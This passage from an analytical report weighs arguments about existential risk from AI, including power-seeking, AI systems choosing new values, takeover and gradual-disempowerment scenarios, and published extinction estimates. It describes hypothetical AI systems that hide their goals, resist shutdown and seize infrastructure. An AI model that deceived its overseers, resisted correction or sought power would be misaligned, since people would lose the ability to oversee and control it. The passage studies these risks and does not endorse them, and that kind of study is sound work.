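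Informal arguments have persuaded few sceptics, so some researchers have turned to mathematics. Turner and colleagues (2021) model power as an agent's ability to reach valuable states in the future. They aim to show that, in a certain sense, most reward functions (rules for scoring outcomes) make it useful to keep options open. Thorstad argues that this result also does not establish catastrophic power-seeking, because an agent can keep its own options open without reducing other people's, and because a result about most possible reward functions does not show which ones training would produce. These criticisms do not settle whether AI systems will seek power, but they show that defenders of the argument have more to prove.

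Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, raises the more basic objection that language models have no goals of their own. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or they die, and natural selection has given them an inner drive to do so. An animal spits out a bitter berry because a dislike of bitterness protected its ancestors from poison. Language models have no such history. They produce text for other people and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen argues that they have no motive to protect themselves or dominate anyone.

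He also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models because they learn human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. These values help them pick out what is relevant. Without such values, he argues, any intelligence would face the "frame problem" of having to consider more facts and possible consequences than any physical computer could work through. He concludes that a machine could never compute a realistic utility function, a formula that assigns a value to every outcome, and so could not pursue the instrumental goals Bostrom describes.

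These are good reasons to doubt that a language model will behave like the paperclip machine, but they are less convincing as reasons to rule out power-seeking. An agent that takes its goal from a prompt still needs to keep running until it finishes the task, so it could have a reason to avoid shutdown even without an evolved fear of death. On Dung's minimal account, it would have a goal if it kept working around obstacles, wherever the goal came from. Power-seeking also doesn't require computing a complete utility function, since humans can't do that and some have still seized control of countries.

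Heylighen accepts that reward hacking is a problem, and thinks the main task is to make language models apply the ethical values they have learned. So even if he is right about autonomous goals, misalignment is still a problem as a product fault. Salib and Goldstein (2025) similarly hold in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that language models do not fit the classic picture of arbitrary goals but have risks of their own.

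If the conflict-of-goals account is right, AI systems with very different tasks should tend to behave in some of the same ways, such as acquiring access they don't need or resisting shutdown, and more capable systems should do so more effectively. There would be evidence against the account if capable agents consistently passed up real opportunities to gain power, even when they had no reason to think anyone was watching. Such evidence is hard to collect because a deceptive system would also behave well in any test it recognised. To avoid treating bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as deceit, an assessor can decide before a test which results would lower the estimate of risk.

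Besides correcting faults, developers would need to limit an AI system's access and resources, keep the ability to switch it off, and design safeguards that would work even if the system was misaligned. They might also decide not to build systems that could overpower humanity. The existential framing affects the assessment here because a company can usually withdraw a faulty product, but a system that resisted withdrawal might make the harm permanent. An assessor using this framing will therefore ask whether a safeguard would hold against a capable opponent, as well as how often it fails by accident.

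A conflict of goals is not automatically existential. Thorstad sets out a longer version of the argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises: (1) powerful AI agents will become feasible; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power; (5) the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered; and (6) this would be an existential catastrophe. The first five concern what will happen. Only the sixth depends on what makes the future valuable, and someone could accept the others but reject it, for instance by holding that wiser successors would make up for humanity's loss of control.

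### An AI system that chooses other values

In both accounts so far, people fail to give an AI system the goals they want it to have. Tubert and Tiehen's existentialist risk could arise even if people succeeded. In *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with the two philosophers, Blackman summarises their position that anyone who creates artificial general intelligence (AGI) also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values it received. On this view, it is impossible to align an AGI's moral values with our own.

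The argument has four steps:

1. Human general intelligence includes the capacity to choose one's deepest values anew.
2. An AI system with general intelligence of the human kind would have the same capacity.
3. Using this capacity could leave the system with values different from those its makers gave it, so it is a capacity for misalignment.
4. Therefore, nobody can guarantee that an AI system with human-like general intelligence will stay aligned.

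*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses a well-known example from Jean-Paul Sartre to illustrate "incommensurable" options, where neither is better but they are not equally good either. A student of Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his elderly mother. If the options were equally good, a small improvement to one would settle the matter. But the student would still be torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war. More information would not necessarily help, since his difficulty is how to weigh such different values.

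People often resolve hard choices by deliberating. In Wang's account, they go from having no preference to having one without learning any new facts. Current AI agents cannot do this because their designers build them to optimise. A self-driving car's planner, for example, combines objectives such as safety, comfort and progress into a single score, using weights engineers set, and picks the route with the best score. Other methods list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, and leave the choice to someone else. To resolve a hard choice as a person might, an agent would have to change its own objectives.

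Wang does not apply this analysis directly to language models. A model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday has no wish to visit either city, and Wang regards it as playing the part of someone making a decision. Developers can train a language model to balance several objectives, such as accuracy and harmlessness, but they settle the trade-offs themselves during training.

#### Does general intelligence require this capacity?

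Many definitions of AGI concern only performance. OpenAI's, for example, refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that standard without ever questioning its deepest values. Tubert and Tiehen's argument is stronger for intelligence that resembles a person's in kind, but a company could build an enormously capable and dangerous system without that kind of intelligence.

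They could reply that some valuable work involves hard choices, so a system would need to be able to make such choices to do that work well. Wang's example of organ allocation helps to test this. Sending livers farther gives very sick patients in other regions a better chance, but it also adds transport time and medical risk. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies, ruled out those that were worse than another in every respect, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The software did useful work without deciding how much weight to give fairness between regions.

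Wang also sketches how an AI agent could recognise a hard choice. The agent would contain several reward models that gave slightly different weights to the same objectives. If they all scored the same option highest, the agent would choose it. Otherwise, it would classify the choice as hard and could ask a person to decide. This design is only a concept, and it would be slow and expensive to run. A self-driving car, for example, cannot consult its passenger at every difficult moment. Still, the design suggests that an agent could recognise a conflict of values without having the authority to settle it.

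*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the ability to set final goals as a feature of human or full autonomy that is not at issue for the autonomous systems it discusses. Developers may therefore be able to build very capable systems without the freedom that worries Tubert and Tiehen. They may not stop there, though, especially if customers want agents that never have to check with them.

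A system that could reason well about ethics could presumably criticise its own values, but it would not necessarily replace them. People sometimes conclude that they have no good reason for an ambition and pursue it anyway. A language model might likewise write a strong criticism of its instructions and then carry them out. Such criticism would more easily lead to new values if the system could store its conclusions and act on them later, or influence the training of its successors.

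#### Must a free choice lead to bad values?

An AI system might choose better values than its makers had. If a racist company built a system to share its prejudices and the system rejected them, it would be misaligned with the company, but most people would be glad. If Tubert and Tiehen's argument is right, alignment isn't guaranteed, but that gives us no reason to expect malice. If the choice is so radical that the system's earlier values don't settle it, those values are a poor basis for predicting whether the new ones will be better or worse.

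It would be just as risky to assume that an intelligent system would reason its way to good values. *Acceptable Misalignment* considers a proposal to build artificial moral agents, systems governed by the same moral standards as people, and concludes that the alignment problem would probably persist. That is plausible, given how often people who share moral standards disagree or behave badly. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) raises another obstacle. An AGI might sense and act on the world so differently from people that the two would lack the common concepts they need to agree on values.

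#### Could a system have the capacity and rarely use it?

Most people keep many of their central values throughout their lives, though they could in principle reconsider them. Sartre's student did not have to abandon either patriotism or love for his mother. Someone can therefore be able to choose new values but very seldom do so, and "impossible to guarantee" is a much weaker claim than "impossible to achieve". Parents cannot guarantee their children's values either, but they often influence them a good deal.

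Rare changes could still matter if there were many systems. Suppose each system had a one in 100,000 chance of adopting dangerous values in a given year. If those chances were independent, about ten in a million systems would do so that year. But copies of the same model might not be independent, since a line of reasoning that persuaded one could persuade many others. The danger would depend on how much harm a changed system could do before anyone noticed. Societies can live with free and sometimes dangerous people partly because no individual can overpower everyone else.

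#### What the existentialist account adds

An AI's values can also change without anything like a free choice. *Bounded Alignment* describes an AGI agent as a complex system that keeps adapting to a complex environment. Nobody could anticipate every situation it would meet, and its initial values might shift as it learned from experience. Whatever their view of freedom, a developer who took this seriously would keep testing the system after release, because it could behave differently a year after it was approved.

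Tubert and Tiehen add the possibility that a system could change its values through reflection alone. If so, preventing it from learning after release might not be enough, and testers would need to check whether its values change when it thinks at length about a moral dilemma or its own purpose. On their account, alignment will also become less secure as AI systems become more like people, even if training methods improve. The most direct remedy is to avoid building human-like general intelligence and to use more limited systems whose final goals people continue to set.

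Evidence against the account is harder to specify. A general-purpose system that did nearly everything people can do, and whose values stayed stable through long reflection, would be good evidence against it. But a defender could reply that the system did not yet have human-like intelligence. To make the claim testable, its supporters would need to define human-like intelligence without mentioning the capacity to choose new values. Otherwise the first premise is true by definition, and we can learn little from it about the systems companies are likely to build.

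The account also differs from Bostrom's on how stable an AI system's goals are likely to be. An agent that cares only about paperclips has a reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing that goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. A system that could freely reconsider its deepest values might abandon paperclips altogether. Developers who made a system's values very hard to change would reduce the risk of such a radical choice, but they would also make mistakes in those values harder to correct.

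### Describing the same evidence in each way

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) shows how much the choice of description matters. Researchers fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) to compare two aims. The first was to give models beliefs, dispositions and principles that would help them flourish if they were the kind of being whose life could go well or badly. The second was to lower the risk that models with such beliefs would pose to humanity if they became extremely powerful. The researchers measured that risk by checking which beliefs and goals the models agreed with and whether the models behaved accordingly. They found a substantial trade-off between the two aims.

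An engineer could describe misaligned values as a side effect of training that improved one quality but worsened another, and recommend that developers adjust the training and measure both again. Someone worried about a conflict of goals would look more closely at what had changed. Standard approaches to reducing existential risk keep an AI system's goals, resources and even its sense of its own worth under human control. A model that resisted this control would be more dangerous if it had more power.

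An existentialist would see a tension between making an AI system safe and letting it have values of its own. The experiments support that idea only indirectly, because the researchers chose the dispositions and trained the models to have them, so the models did not reject the values they had received. The results suggest what a more independent AI system might be like, but leave open whether a system would become independent by itself.

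The key-collecting agent is a much clearer case. It had a faulty goal because it had trained where keys were plentiful, and more varied training would be a sensible response. The agent was not gathering keys to achieve something else, and it had no plan to stop people from correcting it, so its hoarding only slightly resembles the pursuit of resources in Bostrom's argument, even though keys are useful for opening chests. Saying that the agent freely chose its values would be confusing.

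The three invented cases also come out differently.

| Case | Fault in a product | Conflict with a more powerful agent | Free choice of other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Probably, since the system helps users against its developer's wishes | No; the conflict is between people | No; the system does what its users ask |
| Takeover | Yes; its makers did not want the goal it pursues | Yes; it hides its goal and seizes control | Only if it chose the goal itself |
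| Slow handover | Not necessarily; each system may do what people want | Not necessarily; no system has to seek power | Not necessarily; no system has to change its values |

Dung's distinction between alignment and capability makes the entry for a product fault in the pandemic case uncertain. If the system was trying to refuse dangerous requests and failed to recognise this one, it lacked skill. If it recognised that the request was dangerous and helped anyway, it was misaligned with its developer. The death toll would be the same, but the first problem calls for better detection of dangerous requests and the second for changing the system's aims.

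In the slow handover, every AI system could pass every test of alignment, so an assessor who looked only for misaligned systems would miss this case. The assessor would also have to examine which decisions people were giving up and whether people could still reverse them.

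## Tracing the path from a failure to the outcome

A faulty goal does no damage until an AI system, or someone using it, acts on the world. The agent that hoarded keys harmed nobody because it could act only inside a game. After describing what could go wrong, an assessor therefore needs a pathway, a step-by-step account of how that failure could lead to one of the outcomes on the list. Standard methods can trace nearly all of the pandemic case. They usually can't trace the takeover case all the way to its outcome, and in the slow handover there may be nothing for them to trace.

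### From hazard to harm

Chin turns the scheme of hazard, event and consequence into a pathway by adding the steps between them. In the biological example, a company releases an AI design tool, and a malicious user makes and releases a dangerous agent with its help. People can intervene at each step. For example, the developer can limit what the tool can do, and health services can prepare to contain an outbreak.

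Writing out the chain also shows what evidence the assessor needs. AI matters here only if it gives the user "uplift", meaning help beyond what other sources would provide. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that measuring uplift requires comparing similar people with and without AI, and that people doing better on an information task does not prove that they could succeed in a laboratory.

Chin's pathway for a sudden takeover has much less detail. The hazard is a superintelligent AI system, the event is that it makes weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin took the scenario from a work of fiction, and notes that arguments for this danger seldom spell out the physical steps. They present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. This is partly reasonable, since a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which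 moves it will make. But without the intermediate steps, the pathway is hard to check and offers few places to intervene. Chin puts most of the safeguards before the system is built.

Chin gives a historical precedent for each pathway. The precedent for sudden loss of control is the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop them. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. The precedent for gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost a trillion dollars from American share prices, which rebounded within half an hour. Precedents like these can support the early links in an existential pathway, but not the last one, because humanity has recovered from every disaster so far.

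Chin models only one scenario for each risk and gives no probabilities. A safeguard that blocks the modeled scenario may leave open other routes to the same outcome.

### What an existential claim has to add

Sienicki and Sienicki extend the chain. For existential outcomes that begin with a disaster, their sequence is roughly this:

1. An AI system, or people using one, starts a hazardous process.
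2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. Those effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
6. People cannot preserve or rebuild what they need for a future worth having.
7. The loss is permanent.

Some of these steps may happen together, and some disasters may skip one, but each step needs its own evidence. People can easily treat good evidence for an early step as support for the whole chain. For example, an experiment in which an AI system breaks into a computer network provides evidence about the second step but almost none about the sixth.

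Many people expect the chain to break at the fourth step because they assume someone could switch the computer off. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this is often a good safeguard. It works if people notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and can stop those machines without causing something worse. It may not work if other copies are still running, if people have already acted on the system's output, or if a hospital network depends on the system and has no replacement. Safety engineers ask about failed safeguards in any industry, so this step is not specific to the existential framing. However, a global catastrophe requires safeguards to fail only for long enough to let the harm happen, while an existential one also requires every later attempt to fail.

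The harm must also reach far enough to produce the outcome. Extinction requires killing people all over the world, including those who depend much less than others on power grids and supply chains. A process that brought down every government would still need some further way of killing the last survivors. Permanent disempowerment doesn't require anyone to die, but people must lose every realistic means of changing who or what is in charge.

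Recovery is the hardest step to assess. Survivors need knowledge and organisation to rebuild, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress organisation because a society can keep its engineers and equipment but lose the ability to bring them together. Safeguards that look separate may also share a weakness. For example, a country with three emergency plans that rely on the same communications network could lose all three if that network fails.

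Their accounting can be written in words:

chance of an existential outcome = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes existential) + chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" here means a disaster on the scale of civilisation, and "existential outcome" means extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't measure the risk, but using it prevents a mistake about recoverability. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and 10 of those have an existential outcome. If better vaccines prevent 50 of the recoverable catastrophes, the share of catastrophes that become existential doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the world is safer and the number of existential outcomes hasn't changed. Reporting only that share would make the vaccines look harmful.

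The final term in the equation covers futures like the slow handover, for which Sienicki and Sienicki give a shorter chain. People transfer important decisions to AI systems, their real influence declines, they lose the means to get it back, and the loss becomes permanent. The third step is crucial because people delegate decisions all the time, to doctors, pilots and central banks, and can usually change the arrangement if it goes badly.

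### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study that tried to identify the missing physical steps from AI to extinction. The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, and set aside whether it would try. They counted only the death of the entire species, excluding global catastrophes and social collapse.

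The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively" an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for ways AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system somehow launched every warhead in the world. Disease was a plausible extinction threat, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, though deliberate interference with the climate could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable.

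Vermeer writes that an AI system would have to acquire the objective of causing extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the society that supported it had collapsed. He considers all this immensely difficult, but thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps without meaning to. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report found that the AI of early 2025 was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

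The study is useful because it breaks "AI kills everyone" into claims that experts on disease, weapons and the climate can examine. It is also reassuring about accidents, since none of its scenarios could happen without a sustained effort. But the hypothesis was easy to keep, because the team found two routes they could not rule out and neither had to count as conclusive. The first of Vermeer's four requirements needs careful reading, since an AI system could adopt extinction as a means to some other goal.

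Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects instead that people who lost control to an AI system would probably never regain it, so the system would have no time limit. Isolated communities would then be much less of an obstacle to extinction. This is a good reply to the argument from survivors, but it assumes that the AI already has permanent control. In that case the existential catastrophe has happened, whether or not anyone dies later. The RAND team's definition of success excluded permanent disempowerment, so their findings should not reassure anybody about it.

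### Many small failures

Each RAND scenario has a single cause. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most writing on existential risk from AI also describes a single cause, and she calls this usual picture "decisive". In a decisive pathway, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, either kills everyone or does permanent damage. In an "accumulative" pathway, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

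Kasirzadeh's argument draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A disturbance, such as a software fault or a wave of false news, begins in one place and spreads through connections, as the failure of one power station can bring down others. Feedback may then amplify it. A government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, which causes more unrest. Finally, the system may reach a tipping point, where a shock it could once have absorbed changes it abruptly. She applies this to the economy, politics and the armed forces, which are so closely connected that trouble in one tends to affect the others.

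She illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Mass surveillance has become normal, and household devices give criminals a way into networks. Society might survive any one of these problems on its own. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, people don't trust official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response.

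The two pathways differ in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how quickly it becomes critical. In one, the disruption would come from a single superintelligence with access to nearly everything. In the accumulative pathway, many ordinary AI systems each affect part of society, and the danger comes from many things going wrong together, without anyone having to build a superintelligence.

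One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Her reply supports the claim that a collapse could spread everywhere, but not that it would last. The world recovered from the worst of COVID-19, partly because the same connections allowed scientists to share data and companies to ship vaccines. Because her scenario ends with a real possibility of irreversible collapse, it needs a further argument about what would keep survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries.

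The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as an advantage because it is realistic and directs attention to early warning signs. She accepts that researchers still have to work out what those signs are and test the idea with simulations. Until they do, the hypothesis might fit any outcome, since a bad year could count as evidence of accumulating damage and a good one as a temporary recovery. To avoid this, an assessor would need to name some measures in advance, such as how long cities take to restore power after an attack, and accept that society was becoming more resilient if those measures improved.

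The definition of catastrophe creates a narrower problem. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as defining it as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". An assessor who followed that wording strictly would exclude most accumulative pathways before looking at any evidence. The wording seems a poor reason to exclude them, since people would lose just as much.

### Losing influence without a disaster

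Kasirzadeh's pathway ends with a shock and a collapse, but the slow handover involves neither. The best-known argument for taking it seriously is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors. It starts from the observation that the economy, the state and culture serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even when they have no formal power, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate.

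If AI systems could do all that work better and more cheaply, institutions would need people less. A government that got most of its revenue from automated industry, and enforced its laws with machines, could ignore its citizens and still function. People would still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices might have less effect. The problem could also spread between institutions. People usually rely on the state to restrain companies and on public debate to restrain the state, but neither would help much if companies, the state and public debate were all becoming less dependent on people at once. Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power, because a firm or country that kept slower human decision-makers could lose to one that did not.

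One objection is that if AI systems did what people wanted, people could ask them to warn of lost influence and help restore it. That would help, but a warning might not be enough if any firm that slowed down first would still lose money. A stronger objection is that people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies are very careful not to upset them. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers, voters and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and that governments funded by oil revenue have often been less responsive to their citizens. Neither example comes close to a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed, so the question remains open.

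The most serious gap is again permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki note that institutions have often adapted to new technology, as they did to aviation and nuclear power, although this doesn't guarantee they will adapt in time. People who noticed they were losing influence might rebuild human expertise or pass laws to keep certain decisions. Kulveit and his co-authors give reasons why influence could decline, but an existential claim also needs reasons why nobody could reverse the decline in the next thousand years. One possible reason is that AI systems would run the police and armies that any reform had to rely on.

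Even a broad catastrophic analysis can miss the slow handover. Chin includes gradual loss of control, but the pathway Chin models leads from capable AI to lost jobs to people who cannot afford what they need to survive. In the slow handover, incomes rise for forty years, so an assessor watching for poverty would report steady improvement.

An analysis built on single incidents fails for a similar reason. Suppose a government accurately records every serious AI error, investigates each one and fixes the cause. Errors fall every year, which encourages ministries to delegate more work to AI. Eventually the last official who knew how to do the work retires, but nobody files a report because no error has occurred.

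Looking for a takeover would not reveal the slow handover either. In September 2026, after Anthropic researchers had warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed two broad paths that worry experts: people weaponising powerful AI and people losing control of it. The slow handover could count as a loss of control, but an assessor who pictured a rogue system would look for access gained by deception, whereas people willingly gave these systems their access.

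People can gradually lose the ability to take decisions back from AI. Suppose a ministry uses AI to decide who gets disability benefits. In the first year, its staff could resume the work within a week. After ten years, most of them have left. After twenty, the rules have become so complicated that no person can apply them, and switching off the system would leave millions of people without an income. The minister has the same legal authority throughout. If staff decided a sample of cases without AI each year, the ministry would see the change long before it became irreversible.

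### The virus, the weapon or the AI

Tracing a pathway can also raise doubts about whether AI is the right thing to worry about. *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) starts from the standard risk formula, which multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Benthall argues that if someone uses AI to make a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and if a rogue system launches nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the weapons. He finds it strange that warnings about extinction produce alarm about AI rather than about weak public health systems or the lack of nuclear disarmament. AI experts also have no special knowledge of whether such a virus is possible.

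Benthall adds that if a virus of this kind can be made, someone might eventually make it without AI, so AI would only make this happen sooner. People who take the danger seriously should therefore want stronger health institutions and legal liability for anyone who creates such a virus, by any method.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also thinks that people pay too much attention to rogue AI, but he reaches a different conclusion. He thinks the danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) systems would give to whoever used them, including the systems themselves. A deep understanding of nature has both good and bad uses, as when quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and also helped to produce nuclear weapons. Nielsen fears that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all people, and that superintelligence would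 find it much sooner than people would. This is a version of Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis.

Nielsen points out that a few people have tried to destroy the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits in the 1990s, some with scientific training, and some of its leaders worked to bring about an apocalypse. The cult's attacks killed dozens of people. Nielsen worries that AI could make groups like this more competent. Developers can train a system to refuse to help with such attacks, but others can remove that restriction or build a system without it.

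Nielsen concludes that much alignment work could be counterproductive because it makes AI more useful, and so speeds up its development, without protecting the world from dangerous discoveries. He thinks the best reply to this argument is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose, for example by agreeing to protect the ozone layer. He expects this to work for a while, then to fail if AI advances faster than institutions can respond. He admits that the evidence for a recipe for ruin consists of simple models and informal arguments, and that informed people have very different intuitions about it.

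Benthall and Nielsen disagree largely about timing. If AI moved the invention of a deadly virus from 2060 to 2030, Benthall could say that the virus was the hazard in both cases. But the extra thirty years might be enough to develop better vaccines and detection, so the date could determine whether the same virus caused a local outbreak or a global catastrophe. AI could also bring forward several dangerous inventions at once, and a government might manage one but not five. These are reasons to count AI as a cause even when something else kills people directly.

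Benthall's practical advice is still very good for the pandemic case. Better hospitals and disease surveillance would help whether the disease came from a laboratory, a bat or a terrorist who used a chatbot, and even if the forecasts about AI turned out to be wrong. An assessor who put "AI" at the start of the chain and looked only at the developer's safeguards could easily overlook these measures.

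The takeover case is different because the AI system chooses the weapon and could look for another if people secured the first. Benthall recognises that domination by AI involves a different exposure from death by virus, and he suggests studying how people have dominated each other in the past, who would pay the system's running costs, and whether people could sabotage its supplies of energy and components. These are sensible questions that takeover arguments often neglect. Nielsen's criticism of alignment is weaker here, since an AI system with the right goal would have no reason to begin the takeover. Whether alignment work makes the world safer overall depends partly on how likely a takeover is compared with deliberate misuse.

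Neither argument covers the slow handover well. It involves no virus or weapon that could be the direct hazard, and nobody discovers a recipe for ruin. Nielsen comes closer when he observes that people have already delegated life-and-death decisions to machines, including a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike if the country's leaders were killed. But his main concern is destructive power, and the AI systems in the slow handover don't need to destroy anything.

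### The three cases as chains

The table sets out each case in order. An asterisk marks a step that an assessor would normally examine only under the existential framing.

| Step | Pandemic | Takeover | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An AI system helps a small group against its developer's wishes | A company trains an AI system that ends up with a goal its makers did not want | AI systems decide faster and usually better than people |
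| Action | The group starts a pandemic | The system hides its goal until it can act | People, firms and states hand over decisions |
| Spread | Infected people carry the disease across the world | The system seizes the infrastructure it needs within weeks | Competitors delegate too, to avoid falling behind |
| Failed safeguard | Health services cannot contain the disease | Nobody shuts the system down in time | Each handover passes its own review |
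| Immediate result | A tenth of humanity dies, and trade and schooling break down in many countries | Most or all people die or lose all say | Voters and boards can no longer understand the decisions made in their name |
| Chance of recovery | Survivors restore living standards within two generations | *Any survivors fail to regain control, however long they try | *No realistic way remains to take decisions back |
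| Long-term result | *Humanity keeps its prospects | *Humanity is extinct or permanently disempowered | *The future has only a small part of its possible value |

Recovery has no asterisk in the pandemic column because disaster planners already ask how long it would take to reopen schools and restore food supplies. They would have less reason to ask whether rebuilding could become impossible. Someone using the existential framing would check, and might ask whether enough engineers would survive to run the power grid, or whether a second disaster could strike before the recovery was complete. The answers here are reassuring, and the plans for vaccines and hospitals would be much the same without them.

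In the takeover column, the unmarked steps alone describe one of the worst disasters imaginable and would justify nearly all the same efforts to prevent it. The marked steps matter more for deciding what to prepare in case prevention fails. If survivors might regain control after ten years, it could be worth keeping communications and power supplies that no AI system can reach, but if they never could, that money would be better spent on preventing the takeover.

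Without its marked steps, the slow handover describes successful automation. An assessor who stopped at the fifth row might recommend clearer explanations for voters and better training for board members. Only the sixth row gives a reason to ask, before each new handover, how people would reverse it and how long they would still be able to do so.

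## Estimating how likely each outcome is

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were gambling with people's lives and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the whole post, in which Hubinger also admits that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to a BBC report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" and did not spell out how later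 ones might kill everyone.

Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that may become smarter than their supervisors, joined the discussion the next day. In a post he wrote in a personal capacity, quoted in *Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026), he said AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

Many readers took all this as one warning, but the three researchers made different claims.

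| Researcher | Outcome | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within the next decade | Above 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Possibly the next few years | None given |

### What the 10% figure means

Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036 and Coxon's ends around 2030, but some coverage confused the two. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon and changes the date, though the article gives the right person and decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gives 2030 as the date for his 10%. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gives the period as "this decade".

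The date makes a large difference. If a 10% risk fell evenly across ten years, it would come to slightly more than 1% a year, and about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger thinks current models pose little danger, so he presumably puts more of the risk in the later years, which would make his figure for 2030 lower still. On either reading, "10% by 2030" more than doubles the risk for the years it covers. (His "above 10%" is only a minimum, so nobody can work out his exact estimate for any date.)

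Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports the right decade but gives the 10% chance as the risk "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. If, for example, people have an even chance of building adequate safeguards, and AI kills everyone in 20% of the futures without them and in none of the others, the overall chance of extinction is 10%, but the chance without safeguards is 20%. In that case, a reader who mistook the 10% for the chance without safeguards would think safeguards half as valuable as they are.

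The outcome can be just as vague. Benthall finds Marks's phrase grimly funny because it is hard to say what would be *similarly* bad to human extinction. Greaves would count anything about as bad as premature extinction, but readers with different values will imagine different events. "Doom" is ambiguous too. People in the industry often exchange figures for "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI causes a disaster of this kind, and Axios notes that some of them mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Axios lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". These figures may not be comparable, because each person may be estimating the probability of a different outcome.

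### Forecasts that separate extinction from catastrophe

Forecasts are easier to compare when everyone answers the same questions. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave separate forecasts for catastrophe and extinction by 2100. Over several months, they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds. They finished shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their answers are now mainly of historical interest, but few other exercises allow the same comparison.

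The table gives the median answer (the middle one when the answers are ranked) for AI, nuclear war and all causes together. The last column divides the figure for extinction by the figure for catastrophe.

| Group and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
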